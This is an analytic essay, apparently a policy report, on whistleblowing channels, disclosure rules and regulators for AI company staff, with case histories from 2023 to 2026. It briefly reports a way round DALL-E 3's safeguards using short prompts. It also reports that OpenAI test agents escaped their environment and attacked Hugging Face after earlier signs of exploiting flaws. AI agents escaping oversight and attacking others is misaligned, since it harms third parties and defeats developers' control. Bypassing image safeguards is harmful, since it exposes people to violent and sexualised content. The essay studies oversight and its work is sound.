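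According to Bot Mutiny's news summary *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

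METR could publish these conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

That reason is commercial, but it may also be about safety. If rivals learned what was making Anthropic faster, they could copy it, and the whole industry might speed up. The redactions would both protect Anthropic's lead and slow a dangerous race, so an outsider can't tell which aim mattered more to the company.

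The drawback was that outsiders couldn't properly check the conclusion. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of a public benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before. But other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. From those figures alone, a sceptic could reasonably conclude that the acceleration was slight. METR had seen more evidence but couldn't show it, and it acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

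Readers therefore have to consider how independent METR is. Anthropic didn't pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free. One team member turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

The terms of access gave METR the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted information and whether any findings depended significantly on it. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Without those terms, readers might have thought the benchmark figures were all the evidence.

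Earlier METR reviews show why this right is useful. In a review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks, METR (2025) judged the redactions justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers can therefore see that the November redactions were unusually damaging.

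An evaluator who reads both versions of a document can also notice when the public one is too reassuring. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

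A UK House of Commons committee has since asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026) cited commercial sensitivity and the risk of accelerating other developers, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that even good reasons for not publishing information don't justify withholding it from a committee that will keep it secret.

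Byrne is right in principle, because Anthropic's stated reason for refusing applies much less to a confidential reader than to a rival. The company could fairly ask whether MPs and their staff would protect the information as carefully as METR does, but it could address that concern by letting them read the report under supervision, with a technical adviser. Refusing outright also has a drawback, since Byrne took the first refusal as further evidence that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

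Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, took a similar position on the American side in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report, and he urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

### How security researchers disclose software flaws

People who find flaws in software have faced the same problem for decades. If they publish a flaw at once, criminals can exploit it before the vendor (the company responsible for the software) has fixed it. If they tell only the vendor, it may do nothing. Many researchers now use coordinated disclosure, which works in stages:

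1. The finder privately gives the vendor the full technical details.
2. If the vendor doesn't respond, or the flaw affects several vendors, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them and help agree a date for publication.
3. The finder or coordinator publishes the flaw once the vendor has fixed it or a deadline has passed.

The CERT Coordination Center normally gives vendors 45 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it. Project Zero, Google's team of security researchers, gives them 90 days, or only seven if attackers are already using the flaw. If the vendor meets the 90-day deadline, Project Zero generally gives users another 30 days to install the fix before publishing the technical details. These stages resemble the employer, regulator and public tiers of whistleblowing law, with a clear date for the public stage.

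There is reasonably good evidence that publicly disclosing a software flaw makes vendors fix it sooner. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) used records from CERT and the security website SecurityFocus, and found that disclosure made a vendor that hadn't yet released a fix nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. If a vendor had a 1 per cent chance of releasing a fix each day, disclosure would raise it to about 2.5 per cent and cut the average remaining wait from 100 days to 40.

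The data are old, and people don't disclose flaws at random. They may be quicker to publish the ones that attackers are already exploiting, which vendors would hurry to fix anyway. The study also measures the effect of publication, while whistleblowing rules are meant to make employers act before anyone publishes. Deadlines probably do prompt some action before publication, as the threat of an outside report does in Iwasaki's model.

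This method would suit many security weaknesses at AI companies, which are often ordinary software flaws. Once the company has fixed a flaw, publishing it does much less harm. Any weapon-making instructions in the record of a dangerous-capability test, however, will remain useful to criminals even if the company strengthens the model's safeguards. And if the weights are already public, the company can't fix every copy of the model, so no one should publish the test record, even when a disclosure deadline passes.

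Software vendors and researchers also usually agree on what counts as a flaw. A coordinator can reproduce it, and few vendors would argue that intruders should be able to get in. An AI company, though, might accept every result in a test record and still think the benefits of releasing the model outweigh the danger. A deadline can force the company to respond but can't settle that disagreement. And a 90-day deadline may be too long when the company plans to release the model next week.

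The people making the reports also face different risks. Most outside security researchers don't work for the vendor, so it can't fire them, though it may threaten to sue. An AI company employee who sets a deadline could lose their salary, shares and perhaps their visa.

A newer Project Zero practice is easier to apply to AI. In July 2025 the team began a trial. About a week after reporting a flaw, it publishes the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. A regulator could similarly announce that it had received a serious report about an AI company and give the date by which the company must respond. If the company missed that date, the regulator could announce that too and keep the test record secret. It would have to word these announcements carefully, because only a few people may have worked on a particular test, and even the date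 of a report could show managers who had made it.

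## The reporting channels open to staff of AI companies

As of December 2026, the channels open to a tester who wants to report a dangerous model depend on where the tester works, what the job involves and whether the company has broken a rule. California's law on advanced AI protects reports to the employer and to government but not to the public. European Union law protects all three under certain conditions.

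### Company policies

OpenAI has published a detailed reporting policy that covers contractors as well as employees. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), the non-profit behind the advice service Third Opinion, called the policy the most comprehensive among frontier developers in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI had sent OpenAI detailed comments on the previous version, so it was partly assessing changes it had requested.

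The version that OpenAI (2026) adopted on 12 January treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently:

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Fraud, harassment, intentional breaches of AI safety policy | Unsafe model behaviour, weak safeguards, gaps in testing |
| Who handles it | Usually an investigation team | Compliance staff, with experts on the subject |
| What they try to establish | Whether someone broke the law or company policy | Whether the right people are deciding with enough information |
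| Target for acknowledgement | 2 business days | None stated |
| Target for an update | 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | None stated, but staff hear when the review ends |
| Where it may go next | The board's audit committee | Senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's safety committee |

The definition of a safety concern covers any good-faith worry that a product could harm customers, other people or society, even if nobody has broken a law. But the policy states that the review is not a formal investigation.

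Suppose the tester who found that a model could help with biological weapons works at OpenAI, and three managers saw the results before approving the release. Compliance staff could conclude that the right people had made an informed decision and close the case, even though the tester's complaint is that the decision was wrong. Checking the process makes some sense, because a compliance office can't easily settle a scientific disagreement, but the tester may well feel that nobody has answered the concern. If the managers knowingly broke a company safety policy, the tester should name the policy, because an intentional breach counts as misconduct and qualifies for an investigation.

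OpenAI staff can anonymously file reports and exchange messages with compliance staff through the company's Integrity Line. OpenAI's policy also lets them report to an outside authority, such as Congress, the financial regulator or the California attorney general's hotline, without telling the company first.

Anthropic's published policy is narrower. The company told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, that it had a policy but kept it private, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). The next month it published one part, which covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules for managing catastrophic risks, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Employees can use it if they think a manager skipped a required test, but not to report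 that the rules themselves are too weak.

Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy of its own in November 2025 and had not explained why, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Its staff rely on Google's Code of Conduct, which lists reporting channels, forbids retaliation and also covers the wider workforce. Google described its investigation timetable and confidentiality rules in its answers to the institute's survey. Those answers help, but a worker deciding whether to report could more easily hold the company to a published policy.

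### The anonymous channel that California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A *large* frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous year.

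Large developers must give certain employees a reasonable way to report anonymously. The text of the law, reproduced by FindLaw, requires the company to send the person who reported a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken. The company must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom a report accuses.

If an employee reports a danger on 4 January, the first update is due in early February, and the directors must see the report by about the end of March. This is more frequent contact than under the EU Directive, which lets an employer wait three months before giving feedback. But the law sets no deadline for finishing the investigation and doesn't require the company to delay a release in the meantime, so a model could be in public use for weeks before the directors learn that a tester objected.

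OpenAI's January policy doesn't mention monthly updates. The company may send them anyway, and the legal duty applies whatever the policy says, but an employee who read only the policy wouldn't know to expect them.

An employee can use the anonymous channel on a good-faith belief, but the law protects against retaliation only if the employee has "reasonable cause" to believe that the information shows a serious danger or a breach of the law. An employee whose belief is sincere but careless could therefore be entitled to make a report and still lose a retaliation claim.

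### Who can go to the California authorities

SB 53 protects disclosures to the state attorney general, to a federal authority, to anyone with authority over the employee, and to another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists, campaign groups or outside evaluators.

FindLaw's copy of the law defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a theft of model weights that leads to injury or damage, and a loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone. A tester is almost certainly covered, and a security engineer who guards the weights probably is too. A researcher who trains models, or a salesperson who hears about a bad test result, may not be.

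Summaries of the law differ on whom it covers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says employers must notify all employees of their rights, but the statute requires notice only to covered employees. Earlier drafts of the bill may have caused some of the confusion. One would have opened the anonymous channel to any employee and set the threshold for harm at more than 100 people.

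The final threshold is lower but still demanding. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

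- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The tester's evidence seems to fit the first of these, but the company could argue that the model's help was useful without being expert-level, or that the same information was already public in a similar form, which the law excludes. The tester would want a biologist's opinion on both points before relying on the law.

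The definition covers the "storage" of a model as well as its release, which strengthens the case of an engineer who found that hundreds of staff could copy the weights. The engineer would still need to explain how a thief could use the stolen model to cause harm on that scale.

Employees outside the covered group still have some protection. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the think tank also known as LawAI, separates reports of a legal breach from reports of a danger that breaks no law:

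| | The company has broken SB 53 | The company has broken no law |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Protected | Protected if the danger meets the threshold |
| Other employee | Protected under California's general whistleblowing law | Not protected by either law |

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so breaking a published promise can be a breach of the law. A salesperson who learned that the company had skipped a test promised in its framework could report that to the attorney general. The more specific a company's promises are, the more of its staff can report it for breaking them. (This could give a cautious legal department a reason to keep the promises vague.)

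The remedies are fairly strong. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can grant a temporary order while the case continues, and in deciding whether to, it must consider the effect on colleagues who might otherwise speak up. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees. But LawAI notes that these protections cover only people whose contracts fall under Californian employment law.

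### Whether the attorney general can handle a test record

The attorney general's office enforces many laws and has little experience judging biological tests on AI models. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, report that the office has announced it is hiring an AI expert. They argue that a capable regulator would also lead companies to improve their internal channels, so employees would have less need to report outside the company. This fits Iwasaki's model, in which an outside threat supports internal reporting.

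One expert would help, but assessing a record of successful prompts would take a specialist in biological weapons as well as one in AI. The law does at least exempt covered employees' reports from California's public records law, so a journalist or a hostile government can't get one simply by requesting it.

The tester would be wise to start with a summary and let officials arrange a secure way to examine the full record. Starting in 2027, the attorney general must also publish anonymized figures on these reports each year.

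### What New York and Illinois add

New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier developers that take effect in January 2027. New York's legislators removed a whistleblower section from their bill, the RAISE Act, before passing it. The state already had a general whistleblowing law that is broader than SB 53 in some ways. It protects employees, former employees and independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. They normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, unless, for example, the danger is imminent and serious.

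The Illinois Whistleblower Act similarly protects employees who tell a supervisor or a government agency about a substantial and specific danger. The main effect of the AI laws in both states is probably to add duties whose breach a worker can report.

A model trainer in New York who sees a serious danger but no broken law may have better protection than a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco, even though California has a special law for AI whistleblowers. Neither state's general whistleblower law protects a disclosure to a newspaper.

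### The EU's AI Office

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act, which gives AI workers in Europe a much clearer case than they had under the Directive's original list of subjects. The Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The Paris engineer who discovered the unguarded weights could report a suspected breach of the cybersecurity duty. A tester in the same office could argue that the company had failed to reduce a risk it knew about, even if no other law stopped it from releasing the model.

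The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People who work with a model provider can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and the office can send them questions through an encrypted inbox. The Directive's protection against retaliation began to cover reports about the AI Act in August 2026.

Of the public authorities an AI worker might approach, the AI Office is probably best able to handle a secret test record. It employs technical staff and must protect trade secrets. It can also demand documents from a company and evaluate its models, so the tester needn't upload any dangerous prompts.

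The Directive is less clear about when someone who used the tool could go public. It protects people who report to EU bodies, but the deadlines it ties to going public apply to national authorities. A worker who wants a definite date could also send the report to a national authority. A worker in San Francisco can send information to the AI Office too, but shouldn't expect European employment law to stop a Californian employer from retaliating.

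Britain's AI Security Institute has the technical expertise to understand the tester's evidence, but it isn't a prescribed person, so the tester would have to meet the stricter conditions for wider disclosures to report to it.

### Outside evaluators as recipients

Outside evaluators fall between a regulator and the public. They can understand a test record, keep it secret and publish a conclusion without the dangerous details. But they can't compel a company to give them anything, and the company usually decides which staff they may speak to.

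In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give evaluators access from inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman matched the promise the same day. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay but made no similar commitment. Later that month OpenAI published the subjects it wanted assessors to test and seven principles for their work, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One condition is that assessors give the company time to fix problems before publishing them, much as security researchers do for software makers.

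On 29 September the leaders of six companies signed an accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

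The accord could help a worker indirectly, because an evaluator who learned of a concern could take it to directors without going through the managers responsible. But none of the four layers is a reporting channel for staff, and the accord is voluntary. Koch, Turner and Scorah object that a company in a voluntary arrangement shares only what it wants.

OpenAI's first agreements under its pledge show how hard it would be for a worker to report concerns through an evaluator. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week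 review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

Apollo's staff can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages.

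This defeats much of the purpose of approaching the tester, because a confidential report to Apollo would quickly become a report to OpenAI, probably with less anonymity than the Integrity Line offers. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also has a fair reason to keep some control, since an assessor studying one kind of model behaviour doesn't need every secret an employee might share. But OpenAI could protect those secrets and still let any employee tell an assessor, in general terms, that a safety problem exists.

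SB 53 does not list evaluators among the recipients of reports, and OpenAI's policy defines outside authorities as public bodies. Telling an evaluator such as METR about a test result without permission could therefore count as an unauthorised disclosure to a third party, which the policy treats as misconduct. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, says the company told him it had lost trust in him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI disputes the researchers' account of why it dismissed them, but a colleague who had read about the case would probably still hesitate to contact an evaluator.

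Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of organisations but argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. That seems right, since most employees can talk to their colleagues without prior approval. In a letter of 9 September, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) had already asked OpenAI whether it had restricted information for an independent audit by METR and the research group Redwood.

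Apollo won the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, much as METR had at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access, resources or influence over real decisions.

In September, California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which Lau and colleagues describe as frameworks for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. Certification could help workers judge which evaluators to trust, but workers would still need legal protection for talking to them.

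### Going public, and the Right to Warn letter

SB 53 neither forbids employees to criticise their company publicly nor protects them if they do, so the company can still rely on its confidentiality agreements and its ordinary power to dismiss people. Employees take less risk in sharing opinions than in sharing documents, and some companies have promised not to suppress opinions. Anthropic promised in its October 2024 scaling policy that non-disparagement clauses would not stop staff from raising safety concerns in public, but a promise like this doesn't give staff permission to publish test records.

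Staff of the same company can have different rights depending on where they work. OpenAI's policy lists media leaks as misconduct, but its EU appendix says the law may protect workers who tell the media in limited circumstances. The appendix mentions a worker who has reported "internally and/or to a competent authority" without appropriate action, which suggests that an internal report could be enough. But Article 15 of the Directive normally requires a report to a regulator first, so someone who relied on the appendix might go public too soon.

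AI company staff proposed a voluntary public fallback in 2024. On 4 June, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published the Right to Warn letter, which asked for whistleblower protection and "a culture of open criticism", as TechRepublic reported. The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. **No gagging agreements.** The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by taking away money that staff have already earned, such as vested shares.
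2. **An anonymous process.** Current and former staff can raise concerns about risk with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise, and can verify that the process is anonymous.
3. **Open criticism.** Staff can raise concerns with the same recipients and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property appropriately.
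4. **A public fallback.** The company will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In the fourth principle, the signatories conceded that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. They accepted that once an adequate anonymous process reached all three recipients in the second principle, staff should use it first. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to tell the public.

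By that standard, OpenAI's current arrangements are still incomplete. Staff can report anonymously to the company and are free to approach regulators. But a safety concern reaches the board's safety committee only if reviewers choose to send it there, although SB 53 guarantees that directors see reports from covered employees. Staff whom OpenAI hasn't approved have no confidential route to an independent organisation. Under the letter's terms, its signatories could fairly say that their duty to report internally first hasn't begun.

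The letter doesn't define when a process has "failed". A company that replies politely and releases the model anyway might think the process worked. The EU Directive has a similar problem with "appropriate action", but it at least sets deadlines and lets a court decide.

### The federal bill and a possible public fallback

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would create a national rule for the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it as S.1792 in May 2025, and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the House version, H.R.3460. Both went to committee and will lapse unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027. There is little reason to expect Congress to pass it at the last minute, since Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September.

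The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. They could report three kinds of problem:

- a breach of federal law connected with AI
- a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security
- a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology

The last of these would cover the unguarded weights directly, so the engineer wouldn't need to show how a theft might lead to 50 deaths. Workers could tell a supervisor, a colleague with the power to investigate, a federal regulator, the US attorney general or any member of Congress. Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could go to court if it made no decision within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. Employers couldn't make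 workers sign these rights away.

The bill wouldn't protect workers who go public after other reporting channels fail. If a worker reported a concern about a model's weights to an agency and heard nothing for a year, the bill still wouldn't protect them for telling the public. Congress could amend the bill to add that protection. One reason to do so is that the regulatory tier is weak, since no federal agency is responsible for checking every frontier model and the bill wouldn't require anyone who received a report to investigate it.

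A fallback could also influence how people disclose. Workers with no lawful way to go public have no legal reason to prefer a careful statement to an anonymous dump of documents, because neither is protected. A rule that protected only the careful statement would give them one. It would matter most to people who want to keep their careers and would have very little effect on someone already determined to publish everything.

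The main argument against allowing public disclosure as a fallback is that a mistaken disclosure can't be reversed. A worker who misjudges a test record may help somebody build a weapon, a more serious harm than the embarrassment an employer may suffer from a mistaken report of unfair dismissal or a false invoice. AI companies and their staff also disagree about risk in good faith, so a worker could easily mistake a considered refusal for a failure to act. The bill already lets workers go to any member of Congress, who could question the company in public without publishing the evidence. That is a reasonable substitute when a member takes an interest, but members aren't required to take up a worker's concern.

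A narrow amendment could meet much of the objection about dangerous detail. For example, it could protect workers who reported to a federal agency and received no substantive response within 60 days. They could then publicly state the type of danger, when managers learned of it, and that the agency hadn't responded. The amendment could expressly exclude disclosure of model weights, working prompts, weapon-making instructions and unfixed security flaws, regardless of how badly the agency had behaved.

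Such a list would be clearer than the general necessity test in EU law, but it would sometimes protect too little, because the worker couldn't publish the proof if the company denied the statement.

Timing is harder to fix. A 60-day wait is no use when a release is days away, but an exception for emergencies would again leave the worker to judge how dangerous the model is. Congress could instead require an agency to answer within two or three days when a worker reports an imminent release, though the agency would need staff ready to do so. The case for letting a worker skip the regulator would be fairly weak if a competent agency could respond that quickly, but much stronger otherwise.

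The table compares the main channels as they stand in December 2026, along with the federal bill.

| Channel | Who may use it | What it covers | Deadline | Public fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal policy | Employees, contractors and others working for OpenAI | Misconduct and any good-faith AI safety concern | Targets of 2 business days and 30 days for misconduct; none stated for safety concerns | Only where local law provides one, as in the EU |
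| Anonymous channel under SB 53 | Covered employees of large developers | Catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | Monthly updates; directors informed quarterly | No |
| California attorney general or a federal authority, under SB 53 | Covered employees of frontier developers | Catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | None for a response | No |
| Government agencies, under California's general law | All employees | Breaches of law | None for a response | No |
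| Government agencies, under New York's and Illinois's general laws | Employees; in New York, also former employees and contractors | Breaches of law and substantial, specific dangers | None for a response | No |
| EU AI Office | People who work with a provider of general-purpose models | Breaches of the AI Act | The Directive's deadlines are for national authorities | Yes, under Article 15 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Workers who meet the conditions for wider disclosures | Wrongdoing and dangers listed in British law | None | Yes, on similar conditions |
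| Apollo's assessors at OpenAI | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Matters within the agreed assessment | None for answering staff | None for staff, though Apollo can publish the limits on its work |
| Proposed federal Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, serious dangers and security weaknesses | 180 days for a retaliation complaint before going to court; none for the reported danger | No |

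## What happened when AI company staff raised concerns, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, people working at OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic took concerns to managers, directors, lawmakers, a financial regulator and the press. The cases can be compared by what the concern was, who heard it first, how they responded, whether the matter became public, and whether hazardous or security information was disclosed too. Most of the known cases involve OpenAI, and in several only one side has given a full account.

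### A hidden intrusion and a security memo

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from a forum where staff discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems that hold the models. Executives told staff and the board in April, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and seemed to be a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The *New York Times* revealed the intrusion in July 2024, using unnamed sources. Its report told the public about the security failure without printing the stolen details, so it gave little help to anyone hoping to steal the technology.

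Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman AI, wrote an internal memo arguing that the company did too little to protect its model weights and algorithmic secrets from espionage, especially by the Chinese government. By his account, which Mowshowitz relays in *OpenAI #8*, he shared the memo with the board after a major security incident, and the human resources department gave him an official warning for doing so. He says the department also called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive.

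In April 2024 OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking, as The Information first reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, as The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* explains. Office politics could therefore also have played a part in the firings.

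Aschenbrenner said on a podcast that June that the supposed leak was a brainstorming paper on safety. He said he had removed the sensitive parts before sending it to three outside researchers for comment, and that this was normal practice at OpenAI at the time. He also said OpenAI had told him the security memo was the reason it fired him instead of giving him another warning. OpenAI later said his concerns had not led to his departure and disputed his description of its security.

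Aschenbrenner took his memo to the board, which is an internal channel, so the security information stayed where a defender of tiered rules would want it. If his account is right, OpenAI punished him for going to the board, and a colleague who heard about it would have had less reason to do the same. The public eventually learned the memo's argument but not which weaknesses it described.

### An engineer at Microsoft tries everyone

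In late 2023, Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, tested the image generator DALL-E 3 in his own time. OpenAI had built the generator, and Microsoft used it in its products. Jones found what he believed was a way round its safeguards and reported it to Microsoft on 1 December. Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI, which did not reply.

On 14 December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to withdraw the generator. Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete the post, and he did. In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and the attorney general of Washington State. In March he sent letters to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board, and published them.

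Microsoft replied that it had proper internal channels for such reports and that his technique did not get past the safeguards in its own image products. But the news channel CNBC then reported that short prompts such as "car accident" could produce violent and sexualised pictures. Within days Microsoft had blocked some of the prompts, after three months of private reports had led to no such visible change.

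This is the clearest example of escalation among the AI cases, and the only one in which working prompts reached the public. They did little damage because anyone could have typed them by chance and the company could block them centrally. Prompts that drew out weapon-making instructions would have been more dangerous.

Jones first went public two weeks after his initial report. Under the EU Directive, he would have had to go to a regulator first or show that an exception applied. It's hard to say whether going to a regulator would have helped, because in 2023 none was clearly responsible for an image generator's safeguards.

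### The Right to Warn letter and a complaint about contracts

The Right to Warn letter of June 2024 asked AI companies to voluntarily let staff raise concerns publicly if other channels failed. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that eleven of the letter's thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI staff and two came from Google DeepMind. The signatories said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Platformer complained that they offered few details.

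That criticism is fair, but people who say a contract bars them from speaking can't easily give examples without breaking it. The letter disclosed no hazardous capability information, but it also gave outsiders very little to check.

OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The hotline met part of the letter's request, but the signatories also wanted a way to raise concerns with an independent body. The committee was a weaker response. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* notes that OpenAI had announced it only a week earlier and that its members included many of the company's own directors.

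The next month, news broke that unnamed OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about the company's agreements with staff. They alleged that the agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive any reward for doing so. The complaint reached reporters through Senator Chuck Grassley's office. OpenAI said its policy safeguarded the right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process.

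Here the whistleblowers started with a regulator, which made sense, because their complaint was about obstacles to using regulators. It contained no technical secrets.

In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, lawmakers asked whether OpenAI followed its own code for suppliers, which requires whistleblowing channels and strict rules against retaliation. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan asked about the company's whistleblower protections so that they could judge whether the federal government needed to intervene. Later that year, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns. The public criticism probably helped prompt it, though the company may have been planning one anyway.

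### Staff warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two months later, the *New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests (carried in the Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, 2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

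The *Times* reporters had seen the emails, so there is good evidence that someone gave a warning. It is less clear that acting on it would have prevented the attack. "Not properly monitored" could describe many weaknesses, and the agents might have escaped through one that extra monitoring missed.

However, other evidence suggests the warning was justified. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, before the breach, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments. OpenAI published its own technical account of the breach in August.

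In response, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company took every safety report seriously and had dedicated internal channels for them, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the *Times* report. He added that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and needed to improve its safety work faster.

The two employees got a message to the top of OpenAI and received a reply, so the company had a channel for raising concerns. But by Vandekerckhove and James's test, an internal report succeeds only if managers respond to the substance of the concern. The reply was about the release schedule, so the report did not meet that test.

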